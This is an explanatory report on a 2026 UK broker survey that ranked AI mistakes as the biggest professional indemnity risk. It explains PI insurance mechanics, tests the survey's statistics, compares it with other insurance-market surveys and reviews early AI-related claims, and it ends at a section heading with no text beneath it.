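# Everywhen's Finding That AI Mistakes Are the Biggest Professional Indemnity Risk

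## What Everywhen reported and what professional indemnity insurance covers

In August 2026 the UK insurance broker Everywhen published a survey about professional indemnity (PI) insurance, which pays when a client or other third party claims for loss caused by a professional's work. Everywhen asked businesses and professionals to name the biggest PI risk facing organisations today. AI mistakes came first with 41% of answers, followed by cyber risks (35%), compliance failures (23%) and vendor failures (1%). The trade press reported the figures on 19 and 20 August, in articles such as Actuarial Post's *AI overtakes traditional concerns as the biggest PI risk* and Captive International's *AI mistakes identified as biggest new PI risk for businesses* (2026).

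None of the news coverage defines the four answers. An AI mistake is best understood as an error in professional work that began in the output of an AI system, whether or not a person should have caught it. Cyber risk usually means an attack on a firm's computer systems or a failure in them. A compliance failure is a breach of rules the firm must follow, and a vendor failure is a supplier letting the firm down. These categories overlap, since a wrong answer from an AI tool bought from a supplier could count as an AI mistake or a vendor failure.

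Everywhen appears to have issued a press release but no full report. Insurance Edge's *AI Errors Could Be Professional Indemnity Risk* has almost the same wording as the Actuarial Post article, and Captive International changed little beyond adding a few attributions. None of the three outlets links to a longer document, and there doesn't appear to be a public one. Readers have four percentages and about a page of commentary, but not the number of people who responded.

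Much of that commentary comes from Neil D'Mello, a client director at Everywhen. D'Mello says PI has long centred on human judgement, such as the advice somebody gives or the deadline somebody misses. D'Mello thinks technology complicates this, but that using it "doesn't necessarily remove responsibility for the outcome". A business that uses AI-generated information in client work, D'Mello says, needs to understand how the system produced it and keep appropriate checks in place. D'Mello gives brokers much the same advice about their own use of AI.

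D'Mello also adds together the top two answers, AI and cyber, which make up 76% of responses, and takes the total as a sign that businesses increasingly connect their greatest professional risks with technology. The sum is right, but it combines two rather different risks. A firm guards against a criminal stealing client files in different ways than it guards against a chatbot getting a tax rule wrong. Everywhen links cyber to PI because an attack can cause more than disruption or lost data. It can also leave a firm unable to meet its obligations to clients.

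### Who Everywhen is

Everywhen is an insurance broker, though the press release describes it only as "insurance experts", which a reader could easily take to mean an insurer. A broker arranges insurance for clients and usually earns commission or fees on it, while an insurer carries the risk. The Ardonagh Group, an international insurance distribution business, owns Everywhen, which is its UK arm for small and medium-sized companies.

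Everywhen was called Ardonagh Advisory until May 2025. When it announced the change, Ardonagh (2025) said the renamed broker had more than 4,500 staff and over 100 offices, and placed over £5 billion of premium a year for clients. More than 35 brokers within the business, including Towergate and Ethos Broking, began trading as Everywhen only in November 2025 and had half a million customers between them, according to Ardonagh's *Everywhen general insurance businesses begin trading under one unified identity*. The company's income rose 4.7% to £576.04 million in 2025, according to a Companies House filing cited by Kenning (2026) in *Ardonagh reveals advisory growth in year of Everywhen name switch*.

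Geo Underwriting, which Ardonagh listed within the Everywhen platform in 2025, came closer to underwriting than the rest of the business. Geo is a managing general agent, a firm that accepts risks and sets prices on behalf of insurers, whose money is at stake. The listing may be out of date. Insurance Post's *Ardonagh merges global MGA businesses to create $3bn platform Orvia* (2026) reports that Ardonagh has since decided to merge its international managing general agents under a single brand. A few days after the survey came out, McGee (2026) reported in *Briefing* that, according to sources, Ardonagh might also be opening up to the idea of selling Everywhen.

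Everywhen sells PI insurance. Its *Professional indemnity insurance* page offers cover from £1 million to £10 million, and a second page, *Professional Indemnity*, is for other brokers who need cover for clients such as architects, engineers, surveyors, accountants and IT firms. Everywhen's earlier article *How AI and automation is driving liability* is blunter than D'Mello about responsibility. It places liability for an unchecked AI error on the business that used the tool, and ends by inviting readers to review their PI cover. Everywhen's commercial interest doesn't make its findings wrong, but the survey is marketing as well as research.

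### How professional indemnity insurance works

People who sell advice or skilled work can cause a client a loss many times larger than their fee. *What does professional indemnity insurance cover?*, from the insurers' trade body, the ABI, explains that PI insurance covers claims by clients or third parties for losses caused by negligent services or advice, and that professionals can face such claims even when they work for free. The policy pays the cost of defending the claim as well as any compensation, so it is useful even when the client turns out to be wrong.

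Depending on a firm's profession, its policy may cover negligence, which broadly means failing to take the care that a competent member of the profession would take, or "civil liability", a wider term that can include a breach of contract where nobody was careless. Solicitors have the wider kind, and their policies protect partners and employees as well as the firm. Most of these policies will not pay employment tribunal awards, unpaid salaries or ordinary trading debts, according to the Solicitors Regulation Authority's *Professional Indemnity Insurance guidelines* for people with a claim against a law firm. A client who loses money because of a consultant's advice would have a PI claim, but physical accidents, such as the consultant spilling coffee on the client's laptop, fall under public liability insurance.

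No general UK law requires every business to buy PI insurance, but some regulators and professional bodies require it of their members. Everywhen lists solicitors, financial advisers, architects, chartered surveyors and healthcare professionals among those who must hold it. According to Lockton's *Law firms*, law firms in England and Wales need cover of at least £2 million for any one claim, or £3 million for certain types of firm. The Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales (ICAEW) requires cover from every member who holds a practising certificate and is in public practice, however small the income. Many other businesses buy it by choice or because a client's contract requires it.

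A claim here is a demand for compensation, which often starts as a letter and need not reach court. The Solicitors Regulation Authority expects a letter of claim to state what the client instructed the firm to do, how the firm failed to do it, what happened as a result, the client's financial loss and the redress the client wants. A client who loses no money from a firm's mistake has little to claim.

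#### Which year's policy pays

PI policies are nearly always "claims-made", which means they cover claims that clients first make while the policy is in force, whenever the firm did the work. They also cover later claims that arise from a "circumstance", a known fact that may lead to a claim, if the firm told the insurer about it during the policy period. But many policies exclude work done before a set "retroactive date". ICAEW's *Professional Indemnity Insurance Regulations* (2024) require this date to be at least six years back for chartered accountants, or at the start of the practice if that is more recent.

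Suppose a small accountancy firm buys a new policy every January. In 2025 a client asks it to apply for a tax relief worth £60,000. An employee writes the wrong date in the diary, the deadline passes, and the tax authority refuses the application. The client discovers this in February 2027 and demands the £60,000 from the firm.

The 2027 policy pays, although the mistake dates from 2025. If a partner had spotted the missed deadline in November 2026 and told the insurer at once, the 2026 policy would cover the claim, even though the client's demand arrived in February 2027. If the firm had let its insurance lapse at the end of 2026 without reporting anything, no policy would pay. The Association of British Insurers warns of a similar case, in which the incident happens in 2021 and the claim is made in 2022, after the policy has expired. Its example doesn't mention that reporting a circumstance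 before the policy expires can preserve cover for a later claim.

This is why professionals keep buying insurance after they stop work. "Run-off" cover pays for claims that arrive after a firm closes. When a law firm closes and no other practice takes over its liabilities, its last policy extends for six years. ICAEW requires a closing firm to have at least two years of run-off cover, and its former members must then take all reasonable steps to keep cover for another four.

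#### How much it pays

The limit of indemnity is the most the insurer will pay, and the excess is the first part of a claim, which the firm pays itself. ICAEW sets a minimum for the limit and a maximum for the excess. An accountancy firm with fees of less than £800,000 a year needs a limit of at least two and a half times its fees, with a minimum of £250,000. For firms with higher fees, the general minimum is £2 million, though those with fees of more than £50 million may make their own arrangements. These figures date from September 2024 and remain current, as the October 2026 amendments were minor and reflected changes of name, according to the page for ICAEW's *Professional Indemnity Insurance (PII) Regulations* (2014).

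If the firm that missed the deadline earns £400,000 a year, it needs a limit of at least £1 million. If its excess is £5,000 per claim and its lawyers charge £10,000 before the firm agrees to pay the client in full, the bill divides as follows.

| | Total | Firm pays | Insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation to the client | £60,000 | £5,000 | £55,000 |
| Defence costs | £10,000 | £0 | £10,000 |

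The firm pays none of the defence costs because ICAEW's minimum wording does not let the excess apply to them, except on work that needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority. Other professions' policies can differ.

A £1 million limit applies either to each claim separately (an "each and every claim" basis) or to all claims in the year combined (an "aggregate" basis). If a second client claimed £980,000 from the same firm in 2027, the two claims would total £1.04 million, and with an aggregate limit the firm would have to pay about £40,000 on top of its excess. ICAEW accepts either basis for most work and leaves the firm to consider which one suits it.

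The excess can also have a yearly limit. ICAEW caps the total at 3% of fees or £3,000, whichever is higher, which is £12,000 for this firm. If three claims against it succeeded in a year, the firm would pay £5,000 on each of the first two and £2,000 on the third, then no more excess until the next policy began.

### The traditional causes of claims, and where AI comes in

Everywhen's press release lists four causes associated with PI insurance in the past: incorrect advice, missed deadlines, negligence and contractual disputes. None of them is among the answers that the survey reported. The causes overlap, because negligence is a failure to meet a legal standard of care, and giving wrong advice and missing a deadline are two common ways of failing to meet it. A contractual dispute may involve no carelessness, as when the client believes that the fee included a service and the firm believes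 that it never agreed to provide one.

*Top 5 professional indemnity claims for accountants in 2025* (Partridge, 2026) ranks errors in financial reporting first, followed by failures in tax advice and compliance, breaches of confidentiality and data security, failure to detect fraud, and poor advice on business structures and transactions. It does not give the number of claims for each. Partridge works for Marsh, the broker that ICAEW has appointed for its members' PI insurance. The article lists too much reliance on technology without adequate manual checks as one reason for errors in financial reporting.

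Technology was already one cause of an old type of claim, and most AI mistakes are probably best understood the same way. A client who loses money through bad tax advice will complain about the advice, and may never learn that a chatbot wrote the first draft. The same claim could appear as an AI mistake in one record and a compliance failure in another.

Everywhen describes three ways AI can cause this kind of damage. One is by generating a document that contains inaccurate information. Businesses now use generative AI, which produces text or images on request, for research, analysis, letters to customers and preparing documents, so a false figure or an invented source can turn up in almost any of this work.

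Another is an automated recommendation based on flawed data, which can occur even when the software works as intended. If a valuation tool uses property records that are two years out of date, it will produce a plausible but wrong price, and a surveyor who checks only the arithmetic will not find the error.

The remaining route is unchecked AI output that a professional includes in advice. It overlaps with the inaccurate document, but here the error goes out under the professional's own name. If an accountant asks a chatbot for a filing deadline and copies the answer into a letter on the firm's letterhead, the client has no reason to treat that date differently from one the accountant looked up.

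## How much the survey can show, and what other surveys found

Everywhen's percentages record opinions, so their value depends on who answered and what Everywhen asked them. Everywhen does not appear to have published how many people answered, when they answered, how the pollster found them, or the exact wording of the question and its possible answers. The press coverage describes the respondents only as "businesses and professionals".

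That description would fit a random sample of UK firms, Everywhen's own clients, or people who answered a poll on its website, and these groups could give quite different answers. A broker's clients have already bought insurance, and some will have read the broker's articles about AI. Occupation probably matters too, since a solicitor who has read about fake court citations may worry about AI more than a structural engineer does. The question was also about organisations in general, so somebody could answer it from the news without having seen an AI mistake at their own firm.

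The percentages imply that at least 69 people answered, provided that each gave one answer and Everywhen did not weight the results. Only 1% chose vendor failures, and in any group smaller than 67 a single person rounds to 2% or more. The smallest group that fits all four percentages is 69, with 28 people choosing AI mistakes, 24 cyber, 16 compliance and one vendor failures. The percentages set no maximum, since 5,000 people could have produced the same ones.

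Shahid puts compliance failures at 21% in a Law Gazette feature on solicitors' PI insurance. That figure is probably a slip, because Actuarial Post, Insurance Edge and Captive International all print 23%, which also brings the total to 100%.

### The answers on offer

The answers add up to exactly 100%, which suggests that each respondent could choose only one, since totals are usually higher when people can choose several. This format gives a clear ranking but doesn't record second choices, so a risk that every respondent ranked second would score zero. A respondent who thinks AI and cyber are almost equally serious counts only towards the one they chose.

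The reported answers include none of the traditional causes of PI claims, such as wrong advice. Yet Actuarial Post says in its headline that AI "overtakes traditional concerns", and Everywhen says people see AI mistakes as a greater threat than compliance failures "and other established areas of professional risk". Compliance failure is the only long-established concern that got a substantial share, so the headline rests on that comparison alone. Nobody knows how many people would have chosen "wrong advice" if Everywhen had offered it.

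Wrong advice would have been an awkward option to add because AI mistakes are one of its causes, so people would have had to choose between a cause and its result.

The same problem may explain why only 1% of respondents chose vendor failures. Many firms get their AI tools and cloud systems from outside suppliers, so a respondent worried about a supplier's product failing could easily have chosen AI mistakes or cyber instead. The 1% figure is therefore weak evidence that firms trust their suppliers.

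Everywhen also says its findings point to "a significant shift" in professional risk. Showing a shift requires asking the same question at least twice, and Everywhen does not appear to have asked this one before.

### Whether a six-point lead could be chance

AI mistakes led cyber risks by 41% to 35%. Even a well-run survey would get slightly different percentages if the pollster repeated it with different people, so a small lead can appear by luck. When each person gives one answer, the 95% margin of error on the gap between two answers is

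margin = 1.96 × √[ (p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²) ÷ n ]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, written as decimals, and n is the number of respondents. The figure 1.96 is the usual multiplier for a 95% margin. With p₁ = 0.41 and p₂ = 0.35, the part above the division sign is 0.76 − 0.0036 = 0.7564. Its square root is about 0.87, which makes the margin about 1.70 ÷ √n. For 100 respondents that is 0.17, or 17 percentage points.

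| Respondents | Margin on the gap (points) | Plausible range for AI's lead over cyber (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 69 | 20.5 | −14.5 to +26.5 |
| 100 | 17.0 | −11.0 to +23.0 |
| 250 | 10.8 | −4.8 to +16.8 |
| 500 | 7.6 | −1.6 to +13.6 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | +0.6 to +11.4 |
| 2,000 | 3.8 | +2.2 to +9.8 |

A negative number means that cyber could really be ahead. The whole range is above zero only when the margin of error is smaller than the six-point lead, which requires about 800 respondents. Because of rounding, the unrounded lead could be anywhere from five to seven points, which would require anywhere from nearly 1,200 respondents for a five-point lead to about 600 for a seven-point lead.

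With 100 respondents, the margin of error on the 41% alone is a little under ten points, but that margin doesn't apply to AI's lead over cyber. The margin on the lead is much larger, because a respondent who switches from cyber to AI lowers one figure and raises the other. Even a survey of 800 would fail to confirm a true six-point lead for AI about half the time.

AI's 18-point lead over compliance failures is much more reliable than its lead over cyber. A little over 70 respondents would be enough to distinguish it from chance, and the survey must have had at least about that many to produce the published percentages. So the figures probably show that more of the people Everywhen could have asked would choose AI mistakes than compliance failures. Whether they also show that more would choose AI mistakes than cyber depends on the number of respondents, which Everywhen has not released.

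These calculations assume that Everywhen picked its respondents at random from the people it wanted to describe. The formula accounts only for chance, and a bigger sample doesn't correct bias in how respondents were chosen. If Everywhen polled 10,000 readers of a newsletter about AI risk, the margin would shrink to 1.7 points, but we would still learn little about UK professionals as a whole.

### Everywhen's earlier poll

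Four months before the PI survey, Everywhen published another one. Mitchell (2026), in *Cyber-attacks top risk for professional firms in 2026*, reported that 65% of respondents named cyber-attacks as their main concern, followed by economic pressures (18%), professional negligence claims (9%) and regulatory changes (8%).

Everywhen's April and August polls can't show whether concern about cyber fell or concern about AI rose, because Everywhen asked different questions. In April it asked for the biggest risk of any kind facing professional firms, and 65% chose cyber. In August it asked only for the biggest PI risk, and 35% chose cyber, while AI came first. None of the reported answers in April mentioned AI, so a respondent who feared AI most had no obvious way to say so. The same person could have chosen cyber-attacks in April and AI mistakes in August without changing their mind.

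The 9% for professional negligence claims is perhaps the most useful figure in the April poll, because PI insurance mainly covers such claims. Few respondents put them first when choosing among business risks in general. In August, Everywhen asked people to rank the causes of a problem that most April respondents had considered less pressing than a cyber-attack. The published accounts of the April poll don't give a sample size either.

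Everywhen used the April result to argue for more insurance. In *Professional firms face cyber cover gap despite rising threat concerns, Everywhen says*, Bolivar reports its claim that many firms lacked enough cover for their exposure to cyber-attacks. A spokesperson also criticised the tendency to view cyber insurance as optional. In August D'Mello said that insurance arrangements must keep pace with technology. As a broker, Everywhen gains from concern about risk, which could influence the questions it asks and the results it sends to the press. Mitchell and Bolivar both call Everywhen an insurer, which obscures this interest.

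### What underwriters at Lloyd's thought

The Lloyd's Market Association (LMA) represents the businesses that manage underwriting at Lloyd's, the London insurance market. Its survey of AI risks is much better documented than Everywhen's. In April 2025 the LMA sent its members 31 questions and a list of 65 ways in which AI might cause an insured loss, covering ten broad classes of insurance. Members chose which scenarios to answer for. By the end of the third quarter the LMA had received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters, who decide whether to accept risks and at what price. It reported on the four scenarios that had attracted the most answers.

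The PI scenario was that "AI produces erroneous advice/service to clients, causing a loss". The LMA had in mind cases such as an accountancy firm whose software misreads financial data and produces wrong tax advice, a law firm that relies on case law a chatbot invented, or an architect whose drawings contain errors from faulty AI research. Everywhen's respondents presumably understood AI mistakes in a very similar way.

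The LMA gave each scenario two scores out of five. "Viability" came from answers about whether insured firms already used AI in the way described, how widely they did so, and whether the AI was making real-world decisions. "Magnitude" came from estimates of how large a loss might be relative to a typical policy limit. The LMA multiplied the two scores to get an overall impact score out of 25.

| Scenario | Viability | Magnitude | Overall impact | Answers that fit the percentages |
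|---|---|---|---|---|
| PI: wrong advice or service | 2.82 | 3.80 | 10.72 (moderate) | 19 |
| Cyber: AI malfunction stops a computer system | 3.42 | 2.87 | 9.82 (moderate) | 8 or 16 |
| Accident and health: self-driving car injures passenger | 2.60 | 3.15 | 8.19 (low) | 11 |
| Product recall: AI-designed or AI-made product is defective | 1.45 | 3.15 | 4.57 (minimal) | 6, 12 or 18 |

PI had the highest overall score, though the LMA labels it only "moderate", the middle of five grades. The last column is inferred, because the LMA says only that no scenario had more than 19 responses. When asked how widely insured firms used AI, 47% of PI respondents said "in a few cases", 37% "in some cases" and 16% "in majority of cases". With 19 or fewer respondents, those percentages are possible only if there were exactly 19, split nine, seven and three.

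The ranking therefore compares 19 people's views on PI with the views of eight or 16 people on cyber. The two groups were probably made up of different specialists, with their own ideas of what counts as likely. A difference of 0.9 on a 25-point scale means very little in such small groups.

The document is also slightly inconsistent. The LMA's commentary on the PI scenario gives a viability score of 2.73 and an overall impact of 10.37, which differ from the figures elsewhere in the document. Each pair of figures multiplies out correctly, so somebody probably revised the viability score without updating it everywhere. PI has the highest impact and counts as moderate with either pair.

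The verbal labels also need care, because the LMA rounds the two scores differently. It rounds viability to the nearest whole number, so 2.82 becomes a three, or "plausible". But it rounds magnitude down, so 3.8 becomes a three, or "medium", even though it is much closer to a four, or "sizeable". If the LMA had rounded both scores the same way, it would have described the PI scenario as either plausible and sizeable or unlikely and medium.

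#### How large the losses could be

Of the 19 PI respondents, 11 (58%) thought that losses from this kind of error might reach full policy limits, compared with 33% of responses across all scenarios. One person changing their mind would move the PI figure by about five points. Even if the LMA had picked the 19 at random from a much larger group of PI underwriters, the true share in that group could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

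The question was about how bad a loss could be, so a respondent could answer "full limits" while expecting most losses to be small. The LMA also told respondents to assume that the policy covered the loss, and did not give them a particular wording to apply. Its separate review of standard policy clauses deals with coverage, but only for cyber wordings. The survey did not consider losses that AI might prevent, such as a contract error that an associate misses but software catches.

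#### Whether firms manage the risk well

Underwriters were more relaxed about how firms handle AI. Of the PI respondents, 89% rated insured firms' existing risk management as adequate, and the other 11%, or two people, rated it inadequate. Yet when the LMA asked whether firms were testing their AI systems properly, 56% said this was "very likely" and 33% said they didn't know. Some respondents must therefore have rated firms' risk management as adequate without knowing whether the firms tested their AI systems properly.

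The LMA explains that insurers are remote from their clients' use of AI, and that in 2025 they collected little information about it when they sold policies. They also had little claims data, and many respondents said the questions were hard to answer. The 89% is therefore best read as a sign that underwriters had not yet seen much to worry them, and it is poor evidence that firms were checking AI work.

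The LMA suggests that relying on AI may resemble relying on junior staff for tax calculations, legal research or technical drawings, though the scale may differ. If so, an AI mistake is an old kind of PI risk that could now occur more often or in many files at once. This doesn't fit well with Everywhen's description of a changed landscape, but it agrees with D'Mello's point that technology does not remove responsibility.

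All 19 PI respondents thought insured firms were already using AI in this way to some extent, and 79% expected wider use within 12 months. That period has now passed, so the scores describe an earlier stage of adoption. David Powell, the Lloyd's Market Association's head of technical underwriting, described concern as "moderate overall" but expected exposures to grow in the press release that accompanied the results in January, *LMA survey maps underwriters’ views of AI loss scenarios across key lines* (2026).

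### Larger surveys of business risk

The biggest survey to rank AI against other risks is the *Allianz Risk Barometer* (2026), from the insurer Allianz Commercial. In October and November 2025, Allianz surveyed 3,338 people in 97 countries and territories, including its customers, brokers, underwriters, risk consultants and claims experts. Each person named up to three risks that they considered most important for their industry. Cyber incidents came first with 42%, AI second with 32% and business interruption third with 29%. A year earlier, AI had been tenth with 10%.

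A rise of 22 points in a year is too large to be due to chance in a survey of this size, but some of it may come from renaming the category. The previous edition called it "New technologies" and gave the impact of AI only as an example, so someone worried about chatbots in 2024 might not have thought to tick it. Allianz doesn't say how much difference the new name made.

Allianz's 32% is also not comparable with Everywhen's 41%. Allianz's respondents could name three risks, so many of those who chose AI may have considered another risk more serious. Allianz's AI category is broader too, and includes liability, misinformation and the difficulty of getting AI projects to work. A manufacturer worried about losing millions on a failed AI system would count towards the 32%, although that is not a PI risk.

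The British results follow the same order, with cyber first and AI second. AI rose from fifth place, according to Insurance Age's *Cyber remains top business risk but AI rising fast*, though only 131 people took part in the UK. AI came first in seven countries, including Australia, Brazil and Mexico.

A professional could sensibly name AI as a top risk and still want to use it more. When Allianz Commercial asked 1,084 of its respondents about AI's effect on their industry, 44% saw more benefits than risks, 19% saw more risks than benefits, and most of the others did not know yet.

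Allianz's survey covers all kinds of business, from mining to retail. Aon (2026), a broker, surveyed 2,941 decision-makers in 63 countries and published the results for professional service firms separately. Cyber-attacks and data breaches came first again, followed by failure to attract or retain talent, damage to reputation, and an economic slowdown. AI was fifth, though law firms put it fourth. Both groups ranked AI second among future risks, behind cyber.

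Aon's comparison is probably the closest match to Everywhen's April question, because it covers the risks of professional firms in general and AI was one of the possible answers. AI ranked high but not first. The published comparison does not include the number of professional service firms, so small differences in rank may not mean much.

### Surveys of the PI market and of lawyers

Clyde & Co, a law firm that defends professionals against negligence claims, has also surveyed people who work in the UK professional indemnity market. In its *Professional Indemnity Market Report 2023* (2023), 68% of respondents said that the use of AI in professional services increases the risk of practice. The figure rose to 72% in its *Professional Indemnity Market Report 2024* (2024). The 2023 survey drew responses from more than 60 insurers, according to Insurance Post's *Professional indemnity insurers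 raise AI worries*.

The rise is too small to mean anything. Insurance Post's *Professional indemnity rates expected to fall rapidly* reports around 60 respondents in 2024, including underwriters, claims managers and brokers, so four percentage points equal two or three people. The level is more informative than the change because it shows that most of this group already thought AI was adding to professional risk in 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared.

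Respondents could agree that AI increases risk without thinking it was the biggest risk, and AI was one of several things that roughly seven in ten of them saw as important. In 2023, 70% said recessionary pressures and insolvencies would materially influence the PI market over the next five years. In 2024, 74% expected PI claims to become more severe over the next two years.

The 72% figure is two years old, so people who quote it should give the date. Clyde & Co does not appear to have published a later edition of the report. The latest item in its PI Market Report podcast series is a November 2025 episode on AI, according to the firm's podcast page. *Clyde & Co Survey Shows Rapid Escalation of AI, Geopolitical Risks* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that AI was among the fast-growing risks in a survey of global business leaders that the firm published in 2026. That survey covers business in general,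 so it does not update the PI figure.

More recently, *Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors* (Hilborne, 2026) reported that the proportion of lawyers concerned about AI errors and hallucinations (false content that an AI system presents as fact) had risen to 83% by September 2026. One in ten said they were dependent on AI. The 83% figure is more relevant to Everywhen's finding than a general worry about technology would be, because it measures concern about mistakes specifically. But it does not show that lawyers rank AI as the biggest risk, since they could be more concerned about something else.

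### What the surveys agree on

Concern about AI is now widespread among professionals and the people who insure them, and in most of the surveys that covered future risk, respondents expected the risk from AI to grow. Both findings hold without Everywhen's survey. The Allianz and Aon surveys each had thousands of respondents, and the LMA and Clyde & Co surveyed people who know the insurance market well.

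Ranking AI first has less support. Cyber ranked above AI in the Allianz survey, both globally and in the UK, and in the Aon results for professional firms. Everywhen's August survey is the exception, perhaps because its question was narrower. A cyber-attack can close a business for weeks without causing a negligence claim, while a chatbot's wrong answer can go straight into advice. The same person could reasonably rank cyber first among all business risks and AI first among PI risks.

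None of the other surveys, however, tests Everywhen's ranking of AI mistakes above other PI risks. The LMA compared AI scenarios only with each other, so its survey can't show whether underwriters fear AI errors more than ordinary human ones. Clyde & Co's published findings cover whether AI adds to risk, but don't rank it against other causes of claims. Of these surveys, Everywhen's has the least information about its method.

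The agreement among the surveys is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because brokers, insurers and their clients read much the same news. A few widely reported cases of invented citations could raise concern in all of these groups at once. People can also be wrong about what will cost them money. Rosanes (2026), in *Digital health AI adoption is outpacing the policies covering it*, reported that a survey by the insurer Beazley found a gap between what digital healthcare executives fear and what actually leads to claims.

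People close to claims gave different accounts in 2026. American underwriters who insure lawyers reported rising losses and the first AI liability claims (Snape, 2026, *AI liability claims emerging in lawyers' E&O market, EPIC survey finds*). In England, John Wooldridge of the broker Howden told Shahid that there had been "no significant AI-related claims to date" against law firms, but he expected that to change soon.

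## What claims and known errors show so far

AI ranks far higher among businesses' worries than among insurers' losses so far. Allianz Commercial (2026), whose Risk Barometer had ranked AI second among business risks, reported on 19 November that claims data would not yet put it among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. The company added that AI claims may rise sharply as more companies adopt the technology.

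That ranking covers every kind of business insurance, including insurance for fires, ships and factory accidents. PI is a small part of the total, so AI could be a common cause of PI claims without reaching the top 20. The ranking still suggests that AI is not yet a large cost for insurers overall, at least as they now label claims.

### Allianz's four kinds of AI loss

Allianz sorts AI losses by the role AI played. The examples below come from its press release and Hinton's (2026) fuller account, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*. The last column is an inference about which insurance would normally pay.

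| Category | What happens | Example | Likely insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct AI loss | An AI system's output or decision is the main cause of harm | A truck crash victim alleged that a driver-assistance system missed a vehicle in its blind spot | Motor or product liability |
| AI-related loss | AI is an important factor, but the loss comes from a wider business or legal problem | Shareholders sue over "AI washing", meaning that a company exaggerated what its AI could do | Directors' and officers' liability |
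| AI-accelerated loss | Criminals use AI to make an attack or fraud more effective | A deepfake video call tricked an employee of the engineering firm Arup, which lost £20 million | Crime or cyber |
| AI-dependency loss | Something else fails, and reliance on AI makes the loss longer or costlier | An outage hit the platform on which a large retailer ran its AI forecasting and warehouse systems | Cyber or business interruption |

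None of the four examples is a PI claim. The closest match is in Allianz's definition of a direct loss, which mentions wrong AI-generated advice that causes financial loss. The press release gives this as an illustration, without citing a real case.

Other categories could also produce PI claims. If a fraudster used a cloned voice to persuade a solicitor to send a client's house deposit to the wrong account, the client could claim against the solicitor. Clients could also claim against an accountancy firm that missed filing deadlines because its AI software was down for a week. Both would be PI claims involving AI, but neither would result from an AI system giving a professional a wrong answer. A count of "AI-related PI claims" could therefore be much higher than a count of claims caused by AI mistakes.

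The large AI claims fall under other kinds of insurance. Allianz says it is tracking AI claims worth millions of euros, and that cases like the truck crash and the shareholder lawsuits could cost the insurance industry around $100 million. Investors filed 22 AI-related securities class actions in the US in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 16 in the whole of 2025 and seven in 2023. These class actions are against companies and their directors over what they told investors, and have little to do with professional mistakes such as an accountant failing to check a chatbot's tax advice.

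### What solicitors' insurers are seeing

Howden's John Wooldridge said there had been no significant AI-related claims against law firms, which does not rule out small ones. Frank Maher, a partner at the law firm Keystone Law, told Shahid that there had been "limited claims exposure", mainly the risk of adverse costs orders, in which a court makes one side pay the other's legal costs.

Conveyancing, the legal work of transferring property, still produces the most notifications to solicitors' insurers, according to Howden's July 2026 report. Notifications from residential and commercial conveyancing have been falling since 2020, while claims from wills, trusts and probate are still rising. Gallagher (2026), another broker, also says property work accounts for a significant proportion of notifications.

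Brokers describe the overall trend differently. Lockton's *Solicitors' Professional Indemnity Insurance Market Report* (2026) calls claim frequency "relatively stable" but says larger claims are becoming more expensive and complex, particularly in property, corporate, trusts and tax work. Howden's *Solicitors' PII Market Report* (2026) describes notifications as elevated, and Wooldridge refers to an increase over the last three years. The brokers have different clients and may be counting different things. Some notifications are of circumstances that never become claims, so notifications can rise while claims stay level.

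None of this rules out AI as a cause. Howden's figures show what type of work went wrong, but not how the error happened. If a conveyancer relied on a chatbot's summary of a lease and missed a clause that doubled the ground rent, the insurer would probably record a conveyancing claim.

#### American insurers report the first claims

The best evidence of actual PI claims comes from the US. EPIC, a broker, surveyed senior claims executives at 13 insurers that together cover more than 80% of the country's 200 highest-earning law firms. Seven had seen AI-related claims increase over the past year. Eileen Garczynski, who wrote the survey, told Snape that insurers had been asking law firms about AI for several years without seeing any claims.

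According to *More claims, bigger losses, new tech risks* (Sullivan, 2026), EPIC asked about actual malpractice claims, not just concern. The figure of seven counts insurers, each of which may have had one claim or 50. An insurer whose AI-related claims rose from none to one would count as having an increase. EPIC's announcement doesn't give the number of claims, their cost or an example, and it doesn't define "AI-related".

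Older causes of claims still dominate in the same survey. The largest was conflicts of interest, where a lawyer's duty to one client clashes with a duty to someone else. Nine of the 13 insurers had set aside more than $100 million for at least one claim in the previous two years. Only one of the 15 claims of that size appears to have involved litigation, whereas most of the lawyers' AI errors reported in the news were in court filings.

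Howden and EPIC could both be right, because they cover different countries and a claim can be real without being "significant". Both are brokers with an interest in selling insurance, so they gain nothing by playing down a risk. That makes Howden's reported lack of significant claims a little more convincing.

### Lawsuits and incidents are a poor guide to PI claims

Most public figures on AI losses count lawsuits or reported incidents. *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history* (Sellers, 2026) describes a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits in which "deployers" barely feature. Deployers are organisations that use AI systems they didn't build, such as an accountancy firm that subscribes to a chatbot. Nearly all professionals who buy PI insurance are deployers, so the study suggests that AI harm has mostly involved others so far.

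*Traditional Insurance Leaves Enterprises Exposed as AI Liability Claims Surge* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) reports that the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re counted more than 700 US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2020 and 2025, and found that deployers of other companies' AI tools carry most of the risk. That finding concerns who has to bear a loss when ordinary policies cover only part of it. Deployers could therefore be badly exposed to future losses and still appear in few of the cases filed so far.

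Many AI lawsuits are about how AI companies obtained their training data. J.S. Held's *Copyright Cases Dominate as Regulatory and Product Liability Challenges Emerge* (2026) reports 42 new AI lawsuits between April and June, 35% more than in the previous quarter. Copyright and content-creator cases were still the largest group. A novelist's lawsuit against an AI developer, for example, counts toward the total but isn't a claim against a professional.

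Incident counts include many events that PI insurance would never cover. Allianz cites figures from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) showing 179 incidents in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025. The figures come from a public database that relies on voluntary reports, so the rise may partly reflect more reporting. A language model sorts the reports into categories. MIT also classes about half of the incidents as intentional, and intentional acts such as making a deepfake on purpose are not mistakes.

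Incidents don't reliably turn into court cases either. *Visible to the Court* (2026) compared recorded AI incidents with US federal court opinions about AI. Failures and limitations of AI systems, probably the incident category closest to AI mistakes, made up 26.42% of incidents but had no clear equivalent among the opinions. Intellectual property, which accounted for 28.79% of the opinions, had no direct equivalent among the incident categories.

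Federal opinions are also a limited source for professional negligence cases, because negligence in the US is mostly a matter of state law and many cases go to state courts. Others settle before a judge writes an opinion. So the absence of PI claims from these counts is weaker evidence than it first appears.

### Errors that became public

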